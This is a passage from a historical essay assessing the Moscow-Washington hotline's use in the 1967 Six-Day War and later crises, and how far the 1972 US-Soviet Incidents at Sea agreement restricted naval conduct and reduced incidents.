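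The naval signals in the second part of the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, which covers 8 to 10 June, slightly complicate the episode. The fleet commander had sent the order "Recall all strikes" at 10:40, 37 minutes before Johnson's message left, so the aircraft already had orders to turn back. Johnson also didn't tell Kosygin the whole truth when he reassured him, since the pilots' orders had gone well beyond investigation. The message could not have prevented a clash over the outward flight, but it could still explain a launch that Soviet observers might have reported and for which Moscow had an obvious but wrong explanation.

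An American official, Foy Kohler, had telephoned the Soviet chargé in Washington with the same explanation at 10:15, more than an hour before Johnson's message. But Simon and Simon report that Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline.

### The threat of 10 June and the Sixth Fleet

By 10 June Israel had beaten Egypt and Jordan and was taking the Golan Heights from Syria. At 8:48 a.m. Washington time Kosygin warned Johnson that if the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", the Soviet Union would make an independent decision, which could bring the two powers into a clash and lead to a "grave catastrophe". He proposed that both governments demand that Israel stop, said he would warn Israel of necessary actions, "including military", and asked for Johnson's views.

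Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word for "military". The advisers in the White House Situation Room considered whether too polite an answer would look like backing down. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, later said that for the first couple of hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at a meeting of that kind.

Johnson replied at 9:39 with no threat of his own. He told Kosygin that Washington had pressed Israel overnight, that Israel had promised a ceasefire, and that the Israelis now believed the firing had stopped. He added that the United States had no way to reach the Syrian government and hoped the Soviets were making similar appeals there. Kosygin answered five minutes later that the firing had not stopped and that his own people in Damascus reported an Israeli advance. Johnson passed on Israel's assurance that it was not advancing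 on Damascus and asked Kosygin to confirm that he had spoken to the Syrians. Kosygin confirmed this at 11:31. By noon the fighting was dying down, and Johnson ended the exchange by expressing hope for lasting peace.

Meanwhile, Johnson sent Moscow a second message by moving the Sixth Fleet. According to Helms's account, recorded in Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara asked whether to turn the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms observed that Soviet submarines following it would report the turn to Moscow immediately. Johnson told McNamara to go ahead, and McNamara gave the order by telephone. The written order described the move as precautionary, limited how far east and south the ships could go, and forbade anyone to tell the press the reason.

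None of the six hotline messages that day mentions the fleet. Johnson was pleased with this approach. In July he told Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, that he had spoken softly to Kosygin and moved the ships up close, "and they understood that" (Johnson, *LBJ and Arthur Goldberg, 15 July 1967*).

The State Department's later claim that the hotline prevented misunderstanding of American fleet movements is therefore only partly right. Johnson used it on 8 June to explain a flight of carrier aircraft, but on 10 June he deliberately left a movement of the whole carrier force unexplained so that the Soviets would draw their own conclusion. As Miller notes, the American working paper that led to the hotline had warned of "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation". Johnson made such a change even though he could have used the hotline to explain it.

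It is hard to tell how much the exchange did to end the crisis. Miller says the danger passed partly because Israel was getting what it wanted on the Golan Heights. The US ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that Israel had already decided to implement the ceasefire when he received that morning's instructions to press for one, although clear signs of American anxiety had contributed to the decision. Thompson recalled that some of the most useful news came from television, when the Security Council heard that Israel would accept the UN's arrangements for a ceasefire.

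Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this critical moment. That judgment seems too harsh. The Soviet Union had issued a vaguer public threat the evening before, and its diplomats in New York were warning their American counterparts of military measures that same morning. Kosygin would have made his threat even without the hotline. Using it kept the threat private and let him ask for an answer, which he got in under an hour.

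A threat can also give its recipient useful information. The Americans learned from the threat on 10 June that the Soviets cared much more about Syria than about Egypt, a difference that struck Thompson at the time. A blunt message may do more for safety than a friendly one when one side is about to do something it does not realize the other will not tolerate. But it works only if the recipient stays calm, which the hotline could not ensure.

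### Greiner's objection

The Cold War historian Bernd Greiner gives a very different account. In an interview for DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), he said that the two governments activated the teleprinter link a few times for testing but did not use it "in any acute decision-making situations". DW itself adds that leaders used an ordinary telephone instead in 1967 and 1973.

For 1967 both statements are wrong. The Johnson presidential library holds Kosygin's first message, which Discover LBJ lists as *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* includes American staff's notes of when they received and translated the Soviet messages. The two leaders did not speak by telephone during the war, and the calls on the morning of 5 June were between Johnson and his own officials. The crisis was "acute" even in a narrow sense, since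 on 10 June Johnson and his closest advisers spent three hours deciding how to answer a Soviet threat of force.

Greiner has a stronger case when he calls the link symbolic, a way of reassuring the world that both governments had learned something from Cuba. It certainly also served that purpose. He could also defend a weaker version of his objection, that the leaders used the hotline in an acute crisis but we cannot show that it changed the outcome.

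### From 1971 to the 1980s

Simon and Simon count 11 known Cold War episodes in which either side used the hotline. A Fort Detrick spokesman said it had been used more than 15 times by 1990. He must have been counting occasions rather than messages, since the two leaders exchanged 20 messages in June 1967 alone, and perhaps he counted occasions a little differently than Simon and Simon did.

After 1967, the hotline was next used in December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller remarks that the hotline's creators did not have this use in mind.

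According to the State Department's history, the two countries used the hotline again in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. Four months earlier, in the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, they had promised to consult urgently at such moments. But the gravest message of the war, Brezhnev's warning that he might send troops to Egypt unilaterally, went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. This counts against the defenders, who should expect leaders to turn to the hotline when the danger is greatest. It also shows that a good ambassador with a telephone could sometimes do the same job.

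Histories of the hotline usually add the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when Turkey invaded the island, and exchanges under Reagan about Lebanon and Poland. When Simon and Simon wrote, the 1967 messages were the only ones scholars could readily access. Without the texts of the later messages, we can say that leaders used the hotline on these occasions, but not whether they used it to reassure, threaten or merely complain.

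In December 1979 Carter sent a message protesting the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which he later described as the toughest he had sent as president. Soviet troops were already in the country, so the message had little chance of preventing anything, but it made clear to Moscow how seriously he took the invasion.

We therefore know something about the content of hotline messages in three crises. In 1971 and 1979, the Americans used the link to pressure the Soviets or protest to them. The only clear examples of reassurance are from 1967, and Kosygin also used the link to threaten war that same week. The hotline may still have been useful, but the case for it depends heavily on 1967.

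### What the slower channels could have done

The two governments had many other ways to communicate, including embassies, UN delegations, intelligence officers and public broadcasts, so the hotline's value lies in what it added to these. June 1967 allows an unusually direct comparison because officials often sent the same news by more than one route.

| Route | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
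| Hotline | Kosygin's threat, 10 June | 4 minutes to reach Washington; 17 minutes to reach Johnson in translation |
| Hotline | Johnson on the Liberty, 8 June | 7 minutes to reach Moscow |
| US embassy in Moscow | Rusk's cable to Gromyko, 5 June | About 4 hours until Washington had the report of its delivery and Gromyko's answer |
| Soviet embassy in Washington | Telephone call about the Liberty, 8 June | Had still not reached Kosygin after 69 minutes |
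| UN delegates in New York | Soviet warning of military measures, 10 June | Written report reached Washington nearly 7 hours after Kosygin's threat |

The real gap was somewhat smaller than the one in the table. The Americans in New York could have telephoned Washington if Kosygin had not already made the same threat himself. Much of the four hours for Rusk's cable was probably spent decoding it and getting to see Gromyko, and officials could have done both faster. Still, a message and its answer took hours by embassy and about an hour by hotline. That was a large improvement on the 12 hours or more that a message could take in 1962.

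On 10 June Kosygin and Johnson exchanged six messages in just over three hours. At the embassy's speed on 5 June, three rounds of question and answer would have taken about 12 hours. Kosygin had said he would act within a few hours, so by his own deadline he would have had perhaps one answer from Johnson. The fighting stopped before noon, so the slower route might have done no harm. But if Israel had kept fighting for another day, Soviet leaders using that route would have had to decide whether to intervene while knowing much less about what Washington was doing.

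A back channel had already failed that day because it was too slow. The Soviet leadership told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer at the Washington embassy, to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the crisis was over by lunchtime. Simon and Simon draw the opposite lesson, that the hotline was so fast it deprived Moscow of information Sedov could have supplied. Both points are fair, but a leader who must decide within hours cannot wait for information from a lunch meeting.

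Open broadcasts were at least as fast as the hotline. In October 1962 Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, because he could not trust normal diplomatic channels to be quick enough. But broadcasts are public, so Kosygin could hardly have used one to pass on Johnson's explanation about the Liberty without embarrassing Egypt, and Johnson could not have answered a public ultimatum so mildly without seeming to give in.

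Transmission speed was rarely the problem. The American records, including the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, give times for eight of Kosygin's messages. Half arrived within four minutes, and the slowest took 27 minutes. The long delays came from people drafting, arguing and sleeping. On the evening of 6 June, Johnson approved a reply at 7:45, but it did not leave until 8:23.

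The drafting also produced occasional mishaps. When American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, they were told "Comrade Kosygin" and sent a message addressed that way. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end and later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

After the war, Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson praised Kosygin for opening communication over the hotline and said this had helped ease the situation. When Johnson suggested yearly summits, Kosygin answered that he could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Simon and Simon take this as a sign that Kosygin attached no special importance to the link, since he would have used it for ordinary business. They may be right, but Kosygin was also proposing the hotline as a substitute for meeting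 the president, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought it worthless.

### The upgrades of 1971 and 1984

Upgrading the hotline took effort from both governments, so their 1971 and 1984 agreements to do so are better evidence of how much they valued it than its survival is.

In September 1971, when relations were improving, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline. They also signed a companion agreement on nuclear accidents, which gave the hotline a military use beyond conversations between leaders. They would use it, for example, to give notice of missile launches that the other side might misread. The old circuits kept working during the six-year wait for the satellites, but two governments that thought the link vital would presumably have moved faster.

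By July 1984, when the two governments agreed to add facsimile machines to the hotline, relations were much worse. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe the previous November. In May the Soviet Union had announced that it would boycott the Los Angeles Olympics, which opened 11 days after the hotline agreement was signed. Moscow was looking for ways to show displeasure and could have refused the upgrade with almost no harm to itself. It still agreed, which is hard to explain if it thought the hotline was marginal. The machines were in place by 1986.

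Prestige might account for some of this. A direct line to Washington marked the Soviet Union as an equal, and other governments evidently liked the idea, since France agreed on its own link with Moscow in 1966, before anyone had used the American one in a crisis. But the Soviets already had that status in 1984, and a machine for sending maps added little to it. The machine's obvious use was to make a military situation clearer to the other side.

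The two governments paid for a hotline that carried clearer messages before a war, but not for one that could help them end it. Schelling had argued that adversaries would need to communicate during a war to keep it limited and to end it. Miller reports that a Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". In 1991, after both upgrades, the strategist Desmond Ball still found that it could not keep Moscow and Washington connected throughout a nuclear war. Making it survive one would have cost far more than facsimile machines.

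## What the naval rules restricted and what they left free

The hotline left both leaders free to do as they liked in a crisis, but INCSEA consists mostly of things that captains and pilots must not do. The negotiators certainly left out a great deal, but a sceptic who says INCSEA restricted nothing important has to show either that they left out everything the two navies cared about or that the navies had little use for the banned tactics.

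### What the negotiators left out

Submerged submarines are the most serious omission. Smith reports that INCSEA has no rules for encounters between submarines because the Americans insisted on leaving them out. A submarine is valuable because the other side doesn't know where it is. A navy that accepted rules for following foreign submarines would sometimes have had to admit that it was following one.

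The two navies kept following each other underwater and sometimes collided. In November 1974 the USS James Madison, carrying 16 Poseidon nuclear missiles, had just left its base at Holy Loch in Scotland when it hit the Soviet attack submarine that was shadowing it. The Old Salt Blog describes the collision from a secret report that the CIA released more than 40 years later. In February 1992 the USS Baton Rouge and the Russian submarine Kostroma collided near the naval base at Severomorsk, heavily damaging the American boat.

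A rule of conduct might not have prevented the collisions between nuclear submarines, though it is fair to criticise INCSEA for leaving them out while regulating searchlights. Some writers believe that neither crew had located the other before the 1992 collision, and a captain cannot keep a safe distance from a boat he hasn't detected. The James Madison collision also happened in British territorial waters, whereas INCSEA applies to the high seas.

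The Americans refused fixed minimum distances because of a concern for intelligence collection that predated the talks. In February 1971 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the "military and intelligence factors" involved. After the first round, Kissinger (1971) ordered a study in *National Security Study Memorandum 140* that also had to consider how formal any agreement should be. One option was an understanding between the two navies, which would have been even less formal than INCSEA.

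The Soviets accepted general wording in 1972 but never dropped their demand for specific distances. According to Lacy, in the late 1980s they wanted to add these to INCSEA and extend the agreement to submarines. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, was still complaining that the agreement set no limit on how close one side could come to the other.

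Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the Americans should reconsider fixed minimum distances, at least for aircraft. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, 300 feet up and at more than 500 knots. American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, but INCSEA sets no minimum distance to help the captain judge when a pass is too close. Moss adds that radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure, and that modern sensors let ships and aircraft watch each other from further away.

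A fixed distance would have a drawback even now, because the protected area would move with the ship. A captain who disliked being watched could steer towards the observer and force it to retreat, which would help whichever navy had more to hide. The American refusal to accept a fixed distance in 1972 preserved a military advantage but made the rules somewhat less safe, because nobody could prove a violation by measuring the distance between ships.

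INCSEA also did not limit the size of the fleets, their weapons or where they sailed. In March 1971 Admiral Zumwalt, by then head of the US Navy, told a Senate committee that the Navy would lose a conventional war against the Soviet Navy. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he was still warning in 1974, two years after INCSEA, that the United States had lost control of the sea lanes. Zumwalt was asking for ships and may have exaggerated, but INCSEA did not address the problem that worried him. The Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean, which averaged about 35 ships of all types, could stay as long as Moscow wanted.

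### What each navy gave up

The banned tactics had been in regular use. Bogart writes in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book of the same name, that the Cold War was "a hot war" at sea and that Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters. The tactics were useful in different ways, though some of the gains in the table are inferred from how ships and aircraft operate.

| Tactic | Who used it | What it gained them |
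|---|---|---|
| Shouldering: crowding or bumping a ship off its course | Mostly Soviet ships, though American captains also played chicken | Drove off an observer or spoiled a submarine hunt; brought prestige to the captain who did not turn |
| Mock attacks | Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships; American jets flew low over Soviet ones | Intimidated the other crew and gave practice against a likely wartime target |
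| Interference with carrier flight operations | Soviet ships | Disrupted the stronger navy's main weapon without firing a shot |
| Harassment as a political signal | Both navies | Showed displeasure at the other's presence without a formal protest |

The rule about carriers required the clearest sacrifice. A carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind while aircraft take off and land, so even a small ship that crosses its path can stop flight operations. The Soviet Navy gave up a very easy way to obstruct American carriers and received little similar protection in return, because in 1972 it had helicopter carriers but nothing comparable to the American ones.

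By accepting INCSEA's rule on surveillance, Moscow also gave up some of its means of driving American surveillance ships away. The rule requires an observing ship to keep a safe distance but lets it go on observing. A National Defense University study of China argues that harassing American surveillance ships and aircraft is meant to change American behaviour by making the missions more burdensome and riskier, and it draws a parallel with Soviet tactics. The Soviets had been trying to stop American surveillance since the 1950s, when, according to an Air University review of Winkler's book, American "ferret" aircraft flew beside and even inside Soviet territory to detect radars.

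The Americans also made concessions, though smaller ones. Their pilots could no longer make mock attacks on Soviet warships or, after the 1973 protocol, on the cargo ships that Gorshkov had accused them of intimidating. They also accepted the clause requiring caution when approaching the other side's aircraft, a subject they had not been ready to discuss in 1971.

This clause had some practical effect. John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, told reporters in 1983 that the Soviets had objected to the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers approaching American exercises, and that the Americans had "changed procedures to accord with them". Winkler also quotes Lehman as saying that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual review, "those practices stopped". Lehman was defending the agreement and gave few details, but he had no obvious reason to invent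 an American concession.

The Soviets did not always follow the rules. In April 1980 the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County, a landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, where the Soviets protected their missile submarines. The Americans complained of six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. The Soviets may have shown the least restraint where American surveillance threatened something especially valuable to them, but one episode is not enough to establish this.

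INCSEA's clauses on avoiding collisions and using recognised signals largely duplicate the international collision regulations. Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, quotes an American Chief of Naval Operations who raised this objection to a similar agreement with China: "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." But the regulations cover how ships should pass each other safely, and do not stop a crew from aiming a missile launcher at another ship or a pilot from practising a bombing run on it.

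### The Black Sea rammings of 1988

INCSEA also did not settle which waters a warship could enter. Under international law, ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross another country's territorial sea if they do not threaten its peace or security. The United States held that warships could exercise this right without permission. Soviet regulations allowed foreign warships innocent passage only on certain routes, none of which were in the Black Sea.

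In March 1986 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the American view. A Soviet frigate and two border guard vessels confronted them, and the American ships left after about two hours. On 12 February 1988 the same two ships returned. The Soviet frigate Bezzavetny rammed the Yorktown to push it towards international waters, and a smaller frigate, SKR-6, shouldered the Caron. The Yorktown's hull suffered minor damage.

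The Soviet Navy had deliberately used one of the main tactics INCSEA was meant to stop. It could argue that the agreement covered only the high seas, and each government thought it was upholding the law. Rules on how ships should behave when they meet could not settle whether the American ships were entitled to be there. The rammings are strong evidence for the sceptics, because INCSEA gave no protection in a dispute that mattered enough for one government to order a collision.

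The two governments settled the dispute 19 months later, in September 1989, when US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a joint statement that came with an agreed interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. It confirmed that warships needed no permission for such passage, provided they respected the limits in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A Soviet captain could still object if an American ship broke those limits, which rule out weapons practice, launching aircraft and collecting information that would harm the coastal state's security.

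Moscow gave up its legal position, but this was probably a smaller concession than it seems. Lacy notes that in the negotiations on the convention, the Soviet Union had agreed with the United States on nearly every question about the high seas. It had a large navy and fishing fleets that depended on other countries' waters, so it too wanted coastal states to claim less control. Relations were also improving quickly by 1989, as Gray's paradox would lead us to expect when rivals reach an agreement. The two countries' shared interest made it possible to resolve their legal disagreement, but it had not prevented their ships from colliding beforehand.

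*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* points out another limit on INCSEA's reach, objecting that an agreement between navies would not apply to the law enforcement and civilian vessels that China uses against American ships. The Soviets had such vessels too, and two of the three Soviet vessels that confronted the Americans in 1986 belonged to the border guards.

### The drone of 2023

The gap over innocent passage came from a legal disagreement that already existed in 1972, and changes in technology later opened another. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter intercepted an uncrewed US Air Force MQ-9 in international airspace over the Black Sea. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, writes in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russians dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, and that the fighter struck it and it was destroyed. He concludes that this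 would have violated INCSEA if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

The 1972 agreement left out drones because the negotiators wrote rules for the aircraft they knew. Nobody had to insist on the omission, as the Americans did with submarines. The text is similarly dated on lasers, since it bans searchlights but has no rule against lasers that could injure a crew or damage equipment. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), Britain's and Germany's agreements with Moscow also lack such a rule, but all the later agreements have one.

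In November 2017, a Russian Su-30 came within 50 feet of a crewed American patrol aircraft over the same sea where Russian pilots struck a drone in 2023, as Moss recounts in his U.S. Naval Institute article. The 2023 strike therefore does not show that the rules still restrained Russian pilots around crewed aircraft. The pilots may have thought that a drone was a safer target because its loss would kill nobody.

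Shugart suggests that governments may find it easier to lose a drone than a crewed aircraft without escalating, so using drones could ease tension in a crisis. But a fighter that flies in front of a drone has a pilot, and its government would react very differently to losing it. Extending the rules to drones would restrict neither side much and would remove some risk.

### The limits that Washington refused

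INCSEA's omissions are easier to judge beside the restrictions that Moscow later proposed. Between July 1986 and October 1989 the Soviet Union and its allies made nearly two dozen major public proposals for naval arms control. Lacy describes the set that they presented in Vienna in March 1989, at a conference of 35 countries, as their most specific. It would have applied to the waters around Europe, and its main provisions were:

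- advance notice of exercises involving more than 20 combat ships of over 1,500 tons each;
- limits on exercises involving more than 50 combat ships;
- a maximum length of 10 to 14 days for an exercise, with no more than six to eight exercises a year for each side;
- no large exercises in busy shipping or fishing areas, or in important straits;
- a new agreement on incidents at sea for the whole of Europe.

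Other proposals went further. In March 1988 Moscow suggested freezing and then withdrawing both countries' warships in the Mediterranean. According to an American report in February 1989, Moscow was also ready to scrap 100 submarines if the Americans gave up five to seven aircraft carriers. The United States had 14 carriers and the Soviet Union about 280 submarines, so each navy would have lost at least a third of a force it relied on.

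INCSEA applies mainly once ships or aircraft are close to each other. The Soviet proposals would have limited how many ships a navy could send, where they could go and how long they could exercise there. Washington would not accept these limits. William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in October 1988 that the United States could not agree to "additional constraints on its naval activities". Vice Admiral Charles Larson told Congress the following April that the sea lanes mattered as much to the West as the Soviet army's railways did to Moscow. American submariners were equally hostile to sanctuaries for missile submarines. The Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace* treats them as a threat to the freedom of the seas.

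The Soviets seriously worried that ships on exercise could attack before Soviet forces were ready, and even perfect compliance with INCSEA would not have reduced that danger. In 1989 the United States and its allies held a very large exercise in the North Pacific called PACEX 89. Admiral Markov of the Soviet naval staff said that the Americans had given a year's notice, but that the exercise's scale had still surprised Moscow. He feared that the ships could go into full combat within five to ten minutes.

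Even so, Washington's refusals do not show that it rejected every serious restriction. Lacy finds that the Soviet thresholds covered large American surface ships but mostly left out smaller Soviet ships, submarines and land-based naval aircraft. A balanced proposal might have had a better chance, although Lacy also writes that the US Navy wanted "nothing to do with even minor naval arms control measures".

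That attitude is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' argument. Larson opposed even advance notice of exercises, which would have required almost nothing of the Americans, partly because it would set a precedent for including navies in other negotiations. If the US Navy had been willing to accept anything cheap and marginal, it should have accepted this. It rejected the proposal while continuing to meet the Soviets every year under INCSEA, which Lehman had publicly praised. The Navy might have tolerated an old agreement more readily than a new one, but its admirals probably also thought INCSEA was worth having.

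### How far the charge holds

The charge that INCSEA restricted nothing important is largely true for the Americans. Kissinger told Nixon, in a file the CIA released, that the understanding reached in the first round met all the major American objectives. The US Navy kept its submarine operations, its close surveillance and its freedom to deploy, and it gained protection for its carriers. In return it gave up low passes and mock attacks, which were worth much less to it.

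The charge is weaker for the Soviets. Harassment was one of the few ways their navy could penalize American carriers and surveillance ships for operating near it. Giving it up was a real concession, even if they sometimes broke the rules and their commanders were glad to have fewer collisions. So INCSEA restricted something that mattered to one navy, but it did not affect the balance of power between the two.

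The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang has a more general objection. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, in a summary of a talk, reports his view that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The negotiating record supports him on the governments' motives. But a risk-reduction measure is supposed to change the form of a confrontation. If two rival navies still follow each other but no longer aim their weapons or cut across a carrier's bow, they have fewer ways to start a fight by mistake.

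## Judging whether the naval rules made encounters safer

INCSEA could prevent accidental fights only if captains and pilots followed it. Most writers on the agreement think they usually did, and cite a fall in incidents after 1972. The fall was probably real, but the published figures are poor and cannot show that INCSEA caused it. The two navies' conduct in 1973, 1980 and 1983, when relations were under severe strain, is better evidence.

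### What the incident figures count

The most specific figures come from *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, in which Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China. The paper reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of INCSEA's entry into force. Pedrozo took these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and does not define an incident. A collision surely counts, but a low pass or a searchlight may not, and we do not know whether the same definition applied in both years. The decline that Sean Lynn-Jones reported in 1985 was in serious incidents, a narrower class.

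Winkler's lists give a very different picture. Bogart reports that Winkler's book lists about 250 encounters between 1945 and 1972 and over 300 since then. The first list covers 27 years and the second 44, so the average fell from about nine encounters a year before INCSEA to about seven after it, even though the total rose. The earlier list also includes aircraft shot down in the 1940s and 1950s and clashes with Soviet client states, and the later one includes encounters with the Chinese navy. If McVadon's figures are roughly right, neither list can be complete, because 100 incidents a year would have reached the earlier list's total in two and a half years.

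Winkler writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that incidents "dropped off substantially" during INCSEA's first decade. Jared McKinney accepts this in his Air University review of the book and adds that incidents also became less severe. But he complains that Winkler spoke or wrote to nearly every important American and used almost no Russian sources. This matters for the counts because a navy is likely to record the other side's offences more carefully than its own. American low passes over Soviet ships are probably missing from the record both before and after 1972.

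FAS quotes John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, as saying in 1983 that Soviet-American relations at sea were "getting better rather than worse". In 1985 he said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman gave no numbers in either statement, but he had little to gain from flattering the Soviets, since reports of their misconduct would have helped him justify the fleet of almost 600 ships he was building.

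Even deaths are hard to count. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) quotes Winkler's estimate that air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than 100 American and Soviet aviators. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites an account that puts American losses alone at over 200. Figures for near misses at sea are unlikely to be more reliable.

INCSEA may also have changed what crews reported. Before 1972, a captain who complained about a searchlight was asking his government to make a diplomatic protest. Afterwards, the US Navy could raise such complaints at a yearly meeting, so it had a reason to collect them. If crews reported more minor incidents as a result, incidents fell by more than the records show.

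### Other reasons for incidents to fall

Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop in incidents from late 1968 through 1969, without an agreement, and attribute it partly to American expressions of concern. Harassment increased again in 1970, starting with Okean 70, a Soviet exercise that involved over 200 vessels. The number of incidents could therefore change greatly from year to year under the same rules.

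The two governments also began negotiating after this bad spell. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one, with or without an agreement, so some of the improvement after 1972 may have been a return to normal.

Satellites, rather than rules, had made encounters in the air less deadly a decade earlier. McKinney explains that they took over some of the work of American reconnaissance aircraft from 1960, so the most hazardous flights became less common.

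Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, is harder to separate from INCSEA because it helped to produce the agreement. Redden and Saunders say both sides also wanted an agreement because they feared escalation and because their surveillance was becoming more alike. By then Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft were operating off both American coasts, where the Americans could harass them in return. All three conditions would have encouraged restraint even if the talks had failed. But détente was over by 1983, so it cannot explain why Lehman was still reporting good conduct that year and in 1985.

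The end of the Vietnam War probably accounts for part of the early fall in incidents. Moss reports in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Winkler blamed the incidents of the 1960s on the Soviet naval build-up, American involvement in Vietnam and the resulting closeness of the two fleets. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, during the two years in which McVadon's figure fell from 100 to 40.

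The international collision regulations of 1972 are a weaker rival explanation. Governments adopted them that October, five months after INCSEA, but they did not come into force until July 1977, so they could not have bound anyone by 1974. INCSEA itself, however, required commanders to follow the rules of the road. Older collision rules applied during the 1960s, and Soviet destroyers still ran into the USS Walker.

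Changes in how often the fleets met could have raised or lowered the figures. The abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes "several benign years" after 1973, before changes in American policy and strategy brought the two navies into contact more often. Winkler found that their conduct remained correct even then, with small exceptions. Lacy dates the peak of the Soviet Navy's distant deployments to about 1984, so the fleets had plenty of opportunities to collide when Lehman was praising its conduct. A lack of contact therefore cannot explain the good record of the mid-1980s, though it may help to explain that of the mid-1970s.

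### Incidents per encounter

Whether the rules made encounters safer depends on how often the two navies met, as a worked example shows. The figures of 100 and 40 incidents a year are McVadon's, but the numbers of encounters are assumed, because none of these sources gives them. If the navies had 1,000 close encounters a year before INCSEA, the rate was 10 incidents per 100 encounters.

| Encounters a year after INCSEA (assumed) | Incidents per 100 encounters | Fall in the rate |
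|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | None |
| 750 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 60% |
| 1,250 | 3.2 | 68% |

Less contact could explain the whole fall in incidents only if encounters also fell by 60 per cent, which seems unlikely. The Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean had 47 ships when it began reinforcing during a crisis in Jordan in September 1970, and 52 on 4 October 1973, just before the Arab-Israeli war (Goldstein and Zhukov 2004, *A Tale of Two Fleets*). Contact near Vietnam must have fallen, but the Soviets had not withdrawn from the Mediterranean, the other main place where the fleets met.

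Even a smaller drop in contact, combined with a return to normal after a bad year, could explain part of the fall in incidents. Suppose that 100 incidents was a bad year, that a normal year before INCSEA had 70, and that encounters then fell from 1,000 to 800. All of these figures except the 100 are assumed. The rate would have fallen from 7 incidents per 100 encounters to 5, or by 29 per cent, about half the 60 per cent fall in the raw figures. INCSEA would explain only part of this smaller fall, alongside détente and each side's wish to protect its own intelligence ships.

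INCSEA might still have made a large difference, but 60 per cent is not a reliable estimate of its effect. An incident rate also counts shining a searchlight the same as aiming a missile launcher at a carrier, although the second is far more likely to start a war.

### The Mediterranean in October 1973

INCSEA was 16 months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The United States had 48 warships in the Mediterranean that day. The Soviet squadron grew to 69 ships by 14 October. To show its concern about the war, Washington kept its carriers in a fixed area south of Crete, which made them easier for the Soviets to target.

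Goldstein and Zhukov draw on the journal of Captain Yevgenii Semenov, a senior officer on the Soviet squadron's staff. Soviet officers expected American aircraft to destroy most of their ships, so they trained to fire first. Semenov had written in January that the crews were "kamikazes". If a Soviet launcher turned towards an American ship, the American captain could not easily tell whether it was a threat or the start of an attack. INCSEA banned mock attacks to prevent this kind of uncertainty.

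Soviet crews still pointed guns and missiles at American ships despite INCSEA. On 19 October the commander of the US Sixth Fleet, Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, sent a semaphore message asking his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Yevgenii Volobuyev, to comply with the agreement and stop. Volobuyev's staff believed that American jets and helicopters were breaking it just as much. But the State Department had also complained to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, and the naval staff in Moscow ordered the squadron to comply more closely.

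Goldstein and Zhukov call the improvement "short-lived". On 24 October Brezhnev threatened to intervene in Egypt, and the United States put its forces on alert. Two days later the Soviet squadron began intense anti-carrier exercises, with the American carrier and amphibious groups as its targets.

These were probably deliberate acts rather than the mistakes of nervous young captains. Volobuyev wanted to keep the Americans uneasy, and his crew once dropped a grenade into the water as if signalling to a submarine, so that American aircraft would search harder. INCSEA's negotiators had worried about officers starting a fight by accident, and a rule of conduct is much less useful against an admiral who is trying to frighten the other side.

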